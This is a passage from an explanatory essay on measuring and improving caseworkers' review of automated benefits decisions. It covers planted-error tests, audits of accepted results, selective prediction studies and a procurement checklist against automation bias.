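Suppose a benefits agency plants 100 files in which the software's result is wrong, and its caseworkers correct 35. Their estimated catch rate is 35%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 45%. The interval would be wider if a few caseworkers had handled most of the files. This result would refute a manager's claim that staff catch most errors of this kind.

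It doesn't establish the catch rate on real errors, which depends on what those errors are like. The 35 might break down as follows:

| Planted error | Files | Caught | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sum, visible on the main screen | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Payment misclassified, visible only in an attachment | 50 | 5 | 10% |

These caseworkers catch about 15% of real errors if nine in ten of the software's real errors are misclassified payments, and about 55% if nine in ten are wrong sums. An agency can reduce this problem by having a random sample of claims decided again and copying the real mistakes it finds. Mistakes from successful appeals would be a poorer choice, because they are the ones that claimants were able to notice.

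Planting errors also makes errors more common, and people tend to catch a larger share of errors when errors are common. Staff may also recognise an invented claimant, or check harder during a test they know about. All three effects would make the 35% overstate the share of errors staff catch in ordinary work. The test also doesn't measure false overrides, since a caseworker who overturned every result would catch all 100 planted errors. To measure those, the agency needs to include files whose results it knows are right.

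If the planted errors resemble the real ones, the agency can estimate how many real errors it is missing. Suppose the caseworkers also corrected 70 real errors in the same months, and a second team confirmed these corrections. At a catch rate of 35%, there would have been about 200 real errors in total, so about 130 got through. Given the margin of error above, the number missed could be from roughly 90 to 195.

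Planting errors may improve review as well as measure it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The agency must make sure no planted refusal reaches a real tenant, either by inventing the claimants or intercepting the letters.

### Auditing accepted results

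An audit of results that caseworkers accepted finds real errors they missed, so there is no doubt about whether the errors are realistic, as there is with planted ones. But an audit takes far more work per error found than planting errors does. If 3% of accepted results are wrong, auditors who decide 400 of them again will find about 12 errors, and from that sample they could estimate only that the true rate is between 1.7% and 5.2%. Finding 100 missed errors would take more than 3,000 files. An agency with limited staff could plant errors to compare offices or screen designs, and use audits to learn which errors to plant.

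The auditors shouldn't see the software's result or the caseworker's decision before they reach their own, since they are as prone to anchoring as anyone else. They also need some independence from the managers whose performance they measure. American states have long re-examined random samples of SNAP cases, and federal officials check some of that work. In 2015 the Department of Agriculture's inspector general found that states had been explaining errors away instead of reporting them. States had a reason to find fewer errors, because those with high error rates could face financial penalties.

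### Sending humans only some cases

If caseworkers do better than the software on some claims and worse on others, the agency can give each claim to whichever does better on claims of that kind. A cautious version hides the software's result when it is likely to be wrong and lets the caseworker decide. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians, who made diagnosis and treatment decisions for hospital patients described in written cases. They were right 66% of the time without AI and 56% when they saw wrong predictions. When the system withheld those predictions and told the clinicians it had done so, they were right 64% of the time.

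Accuracy almost recovered, but clinicians made different mistakes. Those who learned that the AI had abstained missed 18% more diagnoses and 35% more treatments than clinicians who had no AI. They may have taken the abstention as a sign that nothing was wrong. Benefits staff could draw the opposite conclusion about claims that software refers to them, and treat "needs a human" as a hint of fraud. An agency could test for this by sending them some ordinary claims with the same label.

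The arrangement also depends on the software flagging the claims it is likely to get wrong. If it classifies a redundancy payment as wages with high confidence, no caseworker will see the claim, so the agency still has to audit automatic decisions.

Zerilli and colleagues make this division of work the core of a checklist for officials who buy such systems. It has six principles:

- **Division of labour:** make clear which parts of a task belong to the person and which to the computer.
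- **Complementarity:** give each the parts it does better, and bar people from interfering with the computer's parts.
- **Dynamism:** let person and computer hand work back and forth where both can do it safely.
- **Co-evolution:** let users adapt the system as their needs change.
- **Pragmatism:** fit the system to existing working practices, even if they look old-fashioned.
- **Context-sensitivity:** weigh the other five differently for different tasks.

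The checklist is a synthesis of research and has not itself been tested. Zerilli and colleagues selected 35 systematic reviews from 514 records and were surprised by how little of the work on public administration dealt with automation bias. The checklist's six principles concern system design much more than working conditions, so an agency could satisfy them all and still give caseworkers only forty seconds per file. Unlike Green's proposal, the checklist also doesn't require an agency to test how staff and software perform together.

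Its boldest rule bars people from interfering with a much better system, based on the finding that they can make its results worse. If the agency had applied this rule to income calculation as a whole, the tenant's caseworker could not have corrected the figure, because the software probably calculates most incomes better than she does. The agency could instead let the software add up the payments and have the caseworker decide whether an unusual payment was wages.
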